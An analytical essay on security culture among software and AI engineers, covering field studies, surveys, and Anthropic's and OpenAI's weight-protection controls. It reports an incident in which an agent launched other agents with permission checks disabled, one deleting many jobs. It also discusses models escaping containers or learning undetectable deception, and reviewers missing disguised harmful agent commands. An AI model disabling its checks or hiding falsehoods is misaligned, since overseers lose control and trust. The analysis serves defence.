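Developers can obey every rule about passwords and laptops and still write insecure software. In *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016) spent a year following 37 people who built a web dashboard at a multinational software vendor. The group worked in seven small teams on three continents, and most had little experience of security. The company hired consultants to run a two-month penetration test, in which they tried to break into the product, and then a three-day workshop for 23 of the 37. The researchers watched the workshop, sent out questionnaires and read the bug tracker and meeting minutes. Six to ten months later, they interviewed 14 team members and the consultant.

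The consultants reported 56 flaws, 24 of them critical. The developers fixed about 77% within two months of the workshop and eventually almost all of them. They enjoyed the hacking exercises, and some called the experience an eye-opener. But when asked what had changed in their daily work, the developers struggled to think of anything. One team had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as considering whether a new feature might create a vulnerability. Nobody had become responsible for security, and when asked who was, one developer replied, "All of us [are responsible], or not?"

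Managers ranked new work by its expected business value, and security never reached the list because customers hadn't asked for it. The managers saw security as a general quality that teams should look after themselves, and they considered training sufficient. The developers were waiting for someone above them to make it a requirement. One said of extra security work that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". The 56 flaws got attention because managers could count them and wanted the number to go down.

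*Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017), a later paper by Poller and colleagues that appears to describe the same group, reports that members agreed their routines needed to change, yet defended the structure that stopped them from changing. Perhaps they valued their teams' independence and expected a security requirement from above to reduce it.

The study covered one company and had no similar group without an audit for comparison. Still, the result is hard to dismiss as developers telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The developers didn't claim that the training had changed how they worked, even though they had just taken an expensive and enjoyable course and had good reason to say it had.

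### Security champions

A security champion is an engineer who represents security within their own team. Unlike Microsoft's "security buddies", who came from a central team, a champion works on the same code as their teammates. Two University of South Florida studies help explain why this difference might matter.

*An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, 2020) describes two doctoral students' work inside a software company over a combined year and a half. They wrote code, went to meetings, attacked the company's software and watched how developers and managers reacted to what they found. People sometimes knowingly introduced flaws or left them in place because the company had trouble reconciling its obligations to different parties, a problem that better training would not have fixed.

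In *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (2019), the project's researchers, Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, also reported the reasons people gave for leaving flaws alone. One was that attackers were unlikely to find a bug that had been there for years. Another was that fixing everything would cost too much and the company should concentrate on innovation. The second reason is at least arguable, but the first is risky to rely on because an attacker may have already found an old flaw and kept quiet about it. The researchers concluded that security experts should work side by side with developers.

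Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning*, observed a team that made two security products. A doctoral student worked on the team as a software engineer three days a week for eight months, alongside five other software engineers and network, support and sales staff. About two months before the student arrived, managers had told the team to adopt a secure development process. They gave one engineer, who had a background in security, a role much like a security champion's on top of his normal work.

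For three months little changed. The champion and a colleague worked through compliance checklists on their own, outside the team's plan, and people called this work "burning cycles". The team also installed a scanner to find outside packages with known flaws. It made so many builds fail that engineers couldn't merge their code, so they switched it off by default and filed a ticket to deal with the flaws later.

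Progress began when the champion drew up a threat model of the team's own product and asked everyone for comments. He then introduced a game called security scrum poker, in which everyone read about a flaw and gave it a risk score. If the scores differed, people had to explain theirs, and the group scored again until it agreed. When one engineer tried to save time by going along with the others, the lead engineer told him to defend his score or say why he had changed his mind.

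By talking with the lead engineer, the champion also found causes he could not have found alone. The team had discovered a private key on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The key was left over from a distribution method that the company had stopped using for customers years before but staff still used to set up tests. The team moved the setup script to an internal server.

By the end, the team had recorded 15 security problems beyond those on the checklists, approved eight for work and scheduled six. Engineers had started adding checks on user input without being told to, and one raised a possible flaw in another team's application. But the team still tended to put other work first. After it added some security tasks to a plan, the lead engineer suggested adding "some real tickets" too, and the team later set aside two security tasks to handle urgent customer requests.

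The study doesn't show how well champions work in general, because the researcher had a security background, found flaws and helped build demonstration attacks, so the team effectively had two champions. The order of events is still informative. The managers' instructions, the checklists and the champion's appointment came first and had little effect. The champion had also reported some of the same flaws before, without demonstrations, to no effect. Habits changed only after the whole team began arguing about its own code.

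### Google's survey of software teams

DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* covers far more people than field studies of single teams, but in much less depth. DORA, a Google research programme, surveyed more than 1,350 software professionals from over 70 countries in 2022. The survey focused on the software supply chain, meaning the packages, tools and steps through which code reaches users.

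Respondents rated how well established 13 practices were for the main application they worked on. The practices came from SLSA, a framework for preventing tampering with software as it is built. The most common was building every release on a central automated system, never on a developer's own computer, which 63% called very or completely established. Only 45% said the same about having two people approve every change. The survey also asked how far respondents agreed with statements based on the SSDF, a US government framework.

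DORA found that an organisation's culture predicted its adoption of security practices better than any technical factor did. It classified cultures using a scheme by the sociologist Ron Westrum. In a power-oriented culture, people who bring bad news are punished, and failure leads to a search for someone to blame. In a rule-oriented culture, people neglect colleagues who bring bad news and keep to narrow responsibilities. In a performance-oriented culture, people share risks and investigate failures. Organisations with high trust and little blame were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have adopted more security practices than average.

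Only one of the report's two measures supports the culture finding. The same organisations scored higher on the SLSA practices but no higher on the SSDF statements, although the report credits them with both in one of its headline findings. DORA suspects, plausibly, that people tend to agree with any statement put to them, which would hide a real difference.

The survey also asked about delivery performance: how often a team releases software, how quickly a change reaches users, how often a release goes wrong and how fast the team recovers. Teams with better security practices delivered software better if they used continuous integration, the part of a pipeline that builds and tests each change, but the practices made no difference to delivery without it.

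A similar pattern appeared for organisational performance, or how well the organisation met its goals. Among respondents with above-average continuous integration, 66% of those with stronger security practices reported above-average performance, compared with 45% of those with weaker ones. Among those with below-average continuous integration, the figures were 46% and 33%. Automation probably helps because the pipeline can run the security checks, so they take little extra effort.

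Even so, 56% of respondents agreed that their company's security processes slowed development. DORA describes the effect on delivery as strong and positive in one place and "mixed (though minor)" in another, which is hard to reconcile. In separate interviews, developers complained that the central checks could take hours, and they wanted to run the same tools on their own computers. One said of the company's security team, "I am like most engineers, I avoid them usually." Teams with weak security practices had 1.4 times the odds of high burnout.

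None of this proves that a trusting culture causes better security. Each person answered once, so the survey can't show which came first. Good security might lead to less blame by preventing emergencies, or a company might have both good security and a trusting culture because it is rich and well run. Each person also rated both the culture and the security, so people who like their employer may have rated both generously. The survey also didn't count break-ins, and found only that respondents with better practices expected fewer of them.

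DORA acknowledges some of these problems. It tests more than a hundred relationships for each report, and if none of them were real, the usual 5% threshold would still produce about five apparent findings per hundred. It recruited through mailing lists, an online panel, social media and word of mouth, and the share of respondents with five years' experience or less rose from 14% to 35% in a year. One practice that had appeared to help delivery in every year of the study since 2014 then appeared to harm it. The researchers also wondered whether their security measure partly measured how good teams were in general.

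The survey and the field studies have consistent findings. The developers Türpe studied didn't expect credit for security work, and the engineers Tuladhar studied improved once they could disagree openly about risks. I give that consistency more weight than the figure of 1.6.

### People who build machine-learning systems

Machine-learning engineers face the same pressures, plus attacks that many of them have never had to think about. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on the learning itself, such as doctoring a model's training data or designing inputs that fool it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations how they dealt with such attacks. At each one they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

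Of 28 organisations, 25 gave a usable answer about their tools, and 22 of those lacked the right ones to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" and worried more about phishing and malware. Most of the organisations were in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where one would expect more caution than average.

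The interviews help explain why people saw the problem as someone else's job. Many security analysts assumed that Google and Facebook had already hardened the free toolkits they published for building models. Organisations that rented models from a cloud company expected that company to handle security. Model builders knew their systems but had seldom studied the attacks, while the analysts could not see what happened inside the training systems, so each group could regard the other as better placed to act.

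Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoned training data, the most common answer. No organisation chose an attack through software packages or the machine-learning supply chain, though RAND's experts later rated such attacks feasible even for amateurs.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies from 2021 to 2023 found much the same. Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of security and privacy threats among 72 participants, because getting the system to work came first. At small companies, Bieringer and colleagues found that some practitioners took attacks on machine learning seriously while others had not heard of them or weren't concerned, and that people often confused them with ordinary hacking. Mink and colleagues interviewed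 21 people and blamed a lack of exposure to the attacks and the tools. These studies are dated, because far fewer companies depended on large models then.

The 2026 comparison does little to update them. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals and recruited some of them through a women's cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the answers may be old. People who had studied or worked in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance.) Studying or working in machine learning had no such link.

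These results are fragile. The comparison involved six tests, so a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. Neither security result meets that threshold. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, so the finding about that experience depends on the other two. For privacy, the text and the table contradict each other about whether education or work experience made the difference.

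Kakkad and colleagues wrote two hacking games and tried them on students at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, players corrupted a chatbot by feeding it messages that it would later learn from. The games got the students interested, and Türpe's developers were also interested after their workshop.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Ordinary software security relies on patches. An engineer changes the faulty lines and ships a new version, and the rest of the program should work as before. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed patching among the standard security practices that still needed an equivalent for machine learning.

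Much of a machine-learning system is ordinary code, and engineers can use the usual remedies to fix a bug in a toolkit or a server that accepts requests from strangers. But training spreads the model's learned behaviour across millions or billions of numbers, and no engineer can find the few that cause a particular mistake and correct them.

An attacker can fool a model with inputs such as an image changed too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can retrain the model on the examples they have found, but this may alter behaviour that was fine before. They can also put a filter in front of the model and update it quickly, which is the nearest thing to a patch, but the model still has the weakness. Either defence can work against known attacks and still fail against new ones. Kakkad and colleagues call defences like these proven, while Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed to research showing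 that methods of detecting such inputs were brittle.

Poisoned data causes a longer-lasting problem because deleting the doctored examples from the dataset does not remove what the model learned from them. The surest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoning or retrain on clean data. Both require the developers to know when the poisoning began, and retraining a leading model is very expensive. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, was posting abuse within a day because users had sent it abusive messages.

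Private information that a model has memorised is similarly hard to remove, since the weights contain no separate record to delete. An attacker can also copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This attack relies on the service working normally, so its owners have no bug to fix, though they can limit the number of questions or watch for suspicious customers.

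Some engineers had already accepted this in 2020. One told Siva Kumar and colleagues, "I don't expect any system to be immune from spoofing", and wanted to know how often the system would fail and what the worst outcome could be. Those are questions to ask before training a model, while the answers can still change the design.

### Does the security mindset spread?

Asking such questions early is part of the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail. Ladish and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, argued in 2022 that AI researchers need this habit and that closer contact with security people could help them develop it.

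One argument compares powerful AI systems to attackers. An attacker searches through everything a system allows to find a state its designers didn't plan for. A powerful AI system pursuing a goal also searches, and may find a way to follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. Because its designers can't fully see how it works, they should look for general weaknesses in their safety measures, even when they can't yet describe how anything would exploit them.

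Ladish and Heim gave two examples of researchers failing to do this. In one, a team worries that a code-writing model might be dangerous, so it runs the model in a Docker container and considers the problem solved. A container separates programs from one another, but they still share the core of the operating system, and a capable attacker may find a way out. In the other, researchers have a tool that detects when a model says something its internal states represent as false, and they train the model until the tool stops detecting anything. That training may make the model honest, but it also rewards any change that only makes the falsehood undetectable to the tool.

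Both examples make a good case that researchers should think this way, but they don't show that security staff can pass the habit on. Ladish and Heim admitted that the mindset is hard to learn and harder to teach, and they offered no study of anyone learning it from a colleague.

The best evidence in favour is the engineer on Tuladhar's team who noticed a possible flaw in another team's application, apparently by applying a way of thinking to unfamiliar code. But the flaw was a well-known type of web flaw, which is much easier to recognise than a safety experiment that rewards concealment. The link between security education and concern in the 2026 survey isn't good evidence either, because people who worry about attacks may be more likely to study security.

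Other evidence suggests that even specialists don't easily carry the habit over to systems they don't know well. The analysts who trusted popular machine-learning toolkits in 2020 were security professionals, and suspicion of other people's software is a large part of their job. Yet they assumed that somebody else had checked this unfamiliar technology. Tuladhar's champion had a milder version of the same difficulty. After more than a year and a half on the team, he still proposed fixes that didn't suit the product, because he didn't know in detail how it worked.

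If the mindset depends so heavily on knowing the system, security staff can't teach it to AI researchers in a lecture. They would have to work through the researchers' own experiments with them, as Tuladhar's champion did with his team's code, and they would have a lot to learn from the researchers too. A company could test whether this works by placing security engineers with some research teams several months before others, then asking every team to find the weaknesses in the same unfamiliar safety experiment.

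## What has security changed in the daily work of AI engineers?

Most of what outsiders know about daily work at leading AI companies comes from documents the companies wrote themselves. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 along with Claude Opus 4, then the company's strongest model. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of stronger safeguards for models that might help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. Some of these safeguards limit what users can get from the model, and the rest protect its weights from theft.

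Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them, partly to get practice before they became necessary. This added more than 100 security controls to the existing ones. The company describes four of them at some length, all of which an engineer would notice: approval for access to weights, a ban on unapproved software, stricter rules for changing sensitive code, and egress limits.

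Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles, which the company doesn't define. Microsoft's dozen SDL specialists made up a far smaller share of its employees, but they were only part of its security staff.

### Getting access to the weights

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic wants to load an old checkpoint to find out when a model began behaving oddly. On a cluster run the old, open way, she would have just opened the file. Under ASL-3, she first proves who she is with a physical security key, then writes a justification. A second person has to approve the request when she makes it. Her access expires after a limited period, so if the work takes longer than that, she has to ask again.

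Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes further conditions. The researcher must use an approved device that the company manages. If she has a privileged cloud account, she must log in again every hour. The system rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a thief could not use her login to perform them from his own computer. It also stops her from saving the weights to storage outside the company's control.

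Software enforces nearly all of this, which makes some familiar workarounds harder. Borrowing a colleague's login, for example, is much harder when it also takes a physical key and an approved laptop. A researcher who finds the process tiresome is more likely to request broader or longer access than she needs. Anthropic doesn't say how long the permissions last or how often approvers refuse them, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

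The second approval mainly protects against stolen accounts, because an attacker who takes over the researcher's laptop now also has to deceive another employee. It protects less against the researcher herself, since a colleague might well approve a plausible request from her, which would give her a legitimate reason to be in the system. ASL-3 does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom the February report defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition includes the researcher.

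### Installing a program and changing sensitive code

The researcher next downloads a free tool to help her examine the checkpoint, but her laptop blocks it because it isn't on the company's list of approved programs. This control is called binary allowlisting. Antivirus software usually lets a program run unless it looks harmful, whereas allowlisting blocks every program that nobody has approved. It therefore works against new malware that no scanner detects. It also blocks harmless tools, so a researcher who used to try several in an afternoon now has to ask first. Anthropic hasn't said who decides on these requests or how long a decision takes.

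Allowlisting binaries may affect AI research less than it seems to, because a "binary" is a compiled program and researchers write much of their code in Python. A Python script runs inside another program, the interpreter. Once the interpreter is on the approved list, it can generally run scripts that are not. Allowlisting alone would therefore do little about the malicious packages that worried Nova DasSarma. Anthropic briefly describes separate controls for those, including scanning and verifying packages, but doesn't say whether a researcher can still install a new package with a single command.

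Anthropic introduced stricter rules for changes to sensitive code, such as the program that loads the weights. The rules cover repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Engineers must sign each set of changes cryptographically, so the system can check whose key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. A designated team owns the most critical parts of the code. Some changes also need additional reviews, though Claude helps with the routine ones.

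A signature doesn't show whether the code is good, and an attacker who controls the researcher's laptop might be able to sign changes as her. The extra reviewers are there to catch both problems. An engineer who works on the chat app's design may seldom encounter these rules, because Anthropic describes them only for the sensitive repositories.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a network, so the larger a model's weights are, the longer they take to steal. Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" in 2025 and has not published the rates, but the February risk report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte". In a hypothetical example, a 2-terabyte model could be copied out in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take about 18.5 days.

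| What leaves the network | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete set of weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Raw data from a large experiment | 200 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 44 hours |
| Charts and a summary | 100 megabytes | Under a tenth of a second | 80 seconds |

The extra time gives security staff a chance to notice the theft and stop it. If they need a day to investigate an unusual transfer, they will be far too late in the first case and have more than two weeks to spare in the second. A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 lowers the model's quality somewhat but makes the file a quarter of the size, so the transfer would take under five days. A company therefore has to base its cap on the smallest useful copy of the model.

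The table also shows that the cap would slow legitimate work. A researcher who studies a model's internal activity can easily produce 200 gigabytes of data. If she wants to analyse it on a computer outside the protected network, she will wait nearly two days, and longer if colleagues share the same allowance. Her transfer is also a tenth the size of the model, so it might look like part of a theft and prompt a call from the security team. It makes more sense to run the analysis inside the network and send out only the charts. This takes little extra effort if the tools she needs are already there. If they aren't, she has to get them approved or ask for an exception.

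The harm that egress limits do to legitimate work depends on how much data people need to take out, which varies between companies and can change as they move more tools inside. This may help explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about the limits. Anthropic first had to learn where its data was going, which also helped it detect intrusions. It expects to lower the limits over time, until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove a model before anyone noticed.

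### OpenAI's system, and what other companies have published

OpenAI's researchers request permissions through an internal service called AccessManager, according to the company's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Each resource has a policy, which can be strict or flexible, that determines who must approve a request. More than one person must approve access to storage that holds model weights, and permission for sensitive resources expires unless the researcher renews it.

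AccessManager is also designed to keep people from requesting more access than they need. People usually get access through roles, which are bundles of permissions, and a researcher who doesn't know which role she needs may pick a broad one that is sure to work. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles that included the resource she had searched for. People still checked the suggestion when making the request, and again at the approval step if there was one. This seems a good way to encourage least privilege because it saves the researcher effort while limiting her access. OpenAI did not say how often people accepted the suggestions.

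The two companies' accounts differed more on outgoing traffic. Anthropic's egress limits cap how much data can leave, while OpenAI's research network blocked connections to any outside address that wasn't on an approved list. A researcher at OpenAI might therefore send a large file quickly to an approved destination but be unable to send even a small one anywhere else. Each method covers a gap in the other. A cap slows the theft of weights through an approved address, and an approved list stops the theft of a short but valuable piece of code that is too small for any cap to stop.

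OpenAI wrote its post partly to attract security staff, and some of it is vague. It said its protections for model weights "may include" the measures it listed, and it deliberately withheld details of how it detects intruders. But it was open about the fact that research sometimes required rapid changes to the infrastructure, and that it considered it "vital" in some cases to allow an exception and add other protections to compensate.

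By August 2026, OpenAI had begun to control experiments as well as access. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, it paused many kinds of research work on its clusters and decided one by one which could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), any work that runs code written by a model now needs stronger isolation from other systems. The company had also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that people keep even when they aren't using it. In 2024 a researcher needed permission to open a resource, but by 2026 she might also have to move her experiment to a more secure environment before she could run it.

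Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks for managing the risks of their strongest models, including security commitments. Google DeepMind's draws on RAND's security levels. These frameworks mainly cover how well a company should protect its models, and give much less detail on what a researcher has to do to open a checkpoint or install a program. Google has explained how BeyondCorp controls its employees' access to internal tools, but that system serves the whole company and predates the current concern about model weights. The lack of published detail is not evidence that the three companies have weaker controls, since a company can keep strict rules private.

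Even Anthropic and OpenAI leave out the figures that would best describe their engineers' experience, such as how many people can reach the weights, how long approvals take and how many exceptions are in force. Anthropic has also withheld some of the weaknesses it knows about. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic lists the same ten controls for weights as in February but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. This is a reasonable precaution against attackers, but it means other readers can't rule out a significant gap in any of the controls described above.

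### Hardening Anthropic by July 2027

In April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the old access controls and monitoring weren't built for. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

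This resembles Microsoft's halt to Windows development in 2002, but Anthropic moved only part of its staff and ended the work differently. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Engineers who wanted to get back to their own projects therefore had a reason to finish the security work, which a fixed end date would not have given them, but they also had a reason to interpret the criteria generously. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria or said who judged whether a team had met them.

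Researchers would easily have noticed some of the changes. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, much as OpenAI's research network did in 2024. An experiment that fetched a file from the web partway through would presumably fail until someone approved the connection. Anthropic also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and retired some old shared services that people may have relied on.

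In its public safety roadmap, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to meet its next deadline, 1 July 2027, by completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. These are meant to harden its internal systems against attempts to steal its weights or interfere with training. It had just added the physical security of datacentres, because it is building more of its own. The phrase "strong majority" fits awkwardly with the roadmap's argument that security depends on the weakest link, since a few unfinished items could matter more than all the finished ones.

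Anthropic is also testing a more drastic change to daily work, the isolated networks that RAND lists at SL5. In May 2026 it doubted that these would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, but hadn't announced a similar move for research. It also hadn't published the productivity results, which would be more useful than expert guesses about whether researchers could work this way.

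### Do engineers follow the rules?

The documents are good evidence that the rules exist, and outsiders have checked some of them. Anthropic has had independent auditors examine the design of its ASL-3 controls and holds several standard security certificates, while OpenAI has hired consultants to try to break into its research environment. When software enforces a rule, people's behaviour closely matches it. If a laptop won't run unapproved programs, for example, the company doesn't have to rely on the user to be careful. But software enforces a control only where the company has applied it, and even there people may have permission to bypass it.

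Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it still had to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and get better figures on whether exceptions were ending on time. Some engineers were therefore working outside the new rules when ASL-3 took effect. The company did not say how many exceptions there were, so they could have covered a handful of old systems or a large part of the research clusters. Its reduction of standing access in 2026 suggests that some exceptions remained. Nearly a year after Anthropic announced time-limited access to weights, some accounts still had permanent access to systems that held weights or customer data.

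A gap can also go unnoticed for a long time. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3, until April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological requests were off for all the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The lapse involved contractors and filters rather than engineers and weights, but Anthropic was paying unusually close attention to its safeguards when it happened.

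Approval by a second person depends most on habit, because it protects very little if the approver doesn't read the request. Anthropic hasn't published anything about how carefully its staff consider requests for weights, but it has described how they supervise Claude Code, a coding agent. The agent normally asks before running a command its user hasn't already allowed. The February 2026 report found that these checks were weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every command was harmless and people had stopped expecting trouble. Most users let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

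Requests for weights are probably rarer and more formal, so approvers may take them more seriously. The same problem could still develop, since someone who has approved two hundred honest requests has little reason to study the next one. Anthropic saw something similar in its training work, where reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use too long. A company could test its approvers by occasionally submitting fake requests with poor justifications and counting how many they approve.

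People can also bypass a control without meaning to. In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that, like Microsoft's old signing key, should have been retired long before caused the agent to start several others with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion, since its monitoring didn't cover that employee's use of AI. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on.

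## How do AI companies decide which security risks to accept?

No security team can remove every risk, so someone has to decide which ones the company will accept. AI companies have published a good deal about how they decide this for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, but very little about risks such as an old server or a missing approval step. The steps below therefore apply the usual practice at large companies to an invented AI team. Anthropic probably does something similar, since the October 2024 security plans listed in Anthropic (2026) include an Executive Risk Council that would follow ISO 27001. Under this international standard, the owner of each risk must approve whatever remains of it.

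### From threat model to exception

Suppose a research team is halfway through training a model on an old cluster. The company now requires a second person to approve access to checkpoints, but the old storage system doesn't support approvals, and moving the run would take three weeks.

The security team begins with a threat model. It worries most about an attacker who takes over one researcher's account and copies the latest checkpoint. The team then estimates how likely this is to happen within a year and how much harm it would do. Security staff know more about attackers, but they need to make these estimates with researchers, who know more about what the checkpoint is worth.

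Next they choose controls. They could move the run at once and lose the three weeks, or they could cut the number of people with access from 80 to 12, add an alarm for large copies, and move the storage when the run ends. The right control also depends on what people are doing with the model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely once staff start using them, and adds protections against misuse when customers get access.

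If the team chooses the cheaper option, some risk remains, and a named manager accepts it in writing. The manager should have the budget to remove the risk and be someone who would be held responsible for a theft, so the research director is a better choice than the engineer who made the request. The security team then grants an exception to the approval rule until a fixed date, such as 30 September. On that date, someone checks whether the storage has moved, the alarm has gone off and the estimates still seem right.

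The end date matters because people rarely revisit a decision that isn't bothering anyone. The signing key stolen from Microsoft was still valid more than two years after the company had planned to retire it.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What engineers have reason to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Security team, with engineers explaining the system | The attack is far-fetched |
| Likelihood and harm | Security analysts and the system's owner | The estimate is too high, if a high one brings more work |
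| Choice of control | Security and engineering leads | Another team should operate it |
| Risk acceptance | A manager, more senior for larger risks | Delay would cost more than the risk |
| Exception | Security team | This case is unusual and temporary |
| Review | A risk committee or auditor | Nothing has gone wrong so far |

The last column is an inference from people's incentives, and a decision can change when someone else makes it. If only the security team can accept a risk, engineers can press for speed and leave security staff to worry about theft. If the engineers' own director has to approve the risk, they must explain it to someone who wants the training run finished but doesn't want to have approved the risk if the weights leak. A director whose bonus depends on the next model may still approve risks too readily, so many companies send larger risks to more senior people. Engineers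 then have a reason to describe a risk as just below the level that requires senior approval.

Managers also tend to see exceptions one at a time, but an attacker can combine them. A cluster without approvals, a shared login and a gap in monitoring may each be tolerable alone. A good review therefore covers all the exceptions that affect the same asset, even if different managers signed them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names the people who decide whether to accept catastrophic risks. The company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally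 hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when an important part of the argument is that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure would find that argument convenient.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. At least 200 staff must receive the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get it, but Anthropic decided that some of it was too sensitive to share with that many people.

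### Is half an hour a day worth it?

Companies sometimes choose a security control by calculating how much it would reduce their expected loss, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its cost. Suppose a theft of weights would cost a company $2 billion and its security team puts the chance at 4% a year. The expected loss is $80 million a year. A new control that cut the chance to 1% would reduce the expected loss to $20 million, so it would be worth $60 million a year.

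The control takes each of 300 engineers half an hour a day. Over 220 working days, that is 33,000 hours, or $13.2 million at $400 an hour. The company gains far more than this, so it should adopt the control.

But the security team may have overestimated the control's effect. If the control reduces the chance by a tenth as much, from 4% to 3.7%, it saves only $6 million and the company should reject it.

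| Case | Fall in yearly chance of theft | Harm counted | Expected saving | Cost of engineers' time | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3 points | $2 billion | $60 million | $13.2 million | Gain of $46.8 million |
| Control works a tenth as well | 0.3 points | $2 billion | $6 million | $13.2 million | Loss of $7.2 million |
| Same, but takes 12 minutes a day | 0.3 points | $2 billion | $6 million | $5.3 million | Gain of $0.7 million |
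| Same, at 30 minutes, with $10 billion of harm to outsiders | 0.3 points | $12 billion | $36 million | $13.2 million | Gain of $22.8 million |

A company can't tell from experience which estimate is right, because it would expect one theft every 25 years at 4% a year and one every 27 years at 3.7%. It would learn more by hiring people to attack its systems with and without the control. The engineers could also make the control quicker to use. If it took 12 minutes a day, even the weak version would just about break even, which is a good argument for spending money on easy-to-use security tools.

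The last case adds harm that the company doesn't pay for. For example, a stolen model might help criminals attack hospitals, and most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Once outsiders stand to lose more than $2.4 billion, even the weak, slow control is worth having for society as a whole. An engineer could correctly calculate that the control isn't worth it for the company, but rejecting it would leave everyone else worse off. Laws can make a company count this harm, and promises to the public can do so to some extent.

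### The trouble with red, yellow and green

Many companies skip this arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and harm along the other. Each square is green, yellow or red, and managers deal with the risks in red squares first. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

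A company might call a yearly chance below 5% low and one above 20% high. It might also call harm above $500 million high, and harm between $10 million and $500 million medium. The theft in the example would then have a low likelihood and high harm, which is typically yellow. A 25% chance of losing laptops with customer data, at a cost of $12 million, would have a high likelihood and medium harm, which is typically red. Yet the expected loss from the laptops is $3 million, compared with $80 million from the theft.

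The matrix also doesn't show the benefit of the new control. Cutting the chance of theft of the weights from 4% to 1% is worth $60 million, but both probabilities count as low, so the square stays yellow. A manager with a target of fewer red squares would fix the laptops rather than add the control.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when common risks are mild and rare ones are severe, and can then do worse than choosing at random. Security risks often follow this pattern, since phishing emails arrive every day and a state may try to steal a model only once. He also pointed out that two careful people can put the same risk in different squares, and that the colours are a poor guide to spending because they leave out what each remedy costs.

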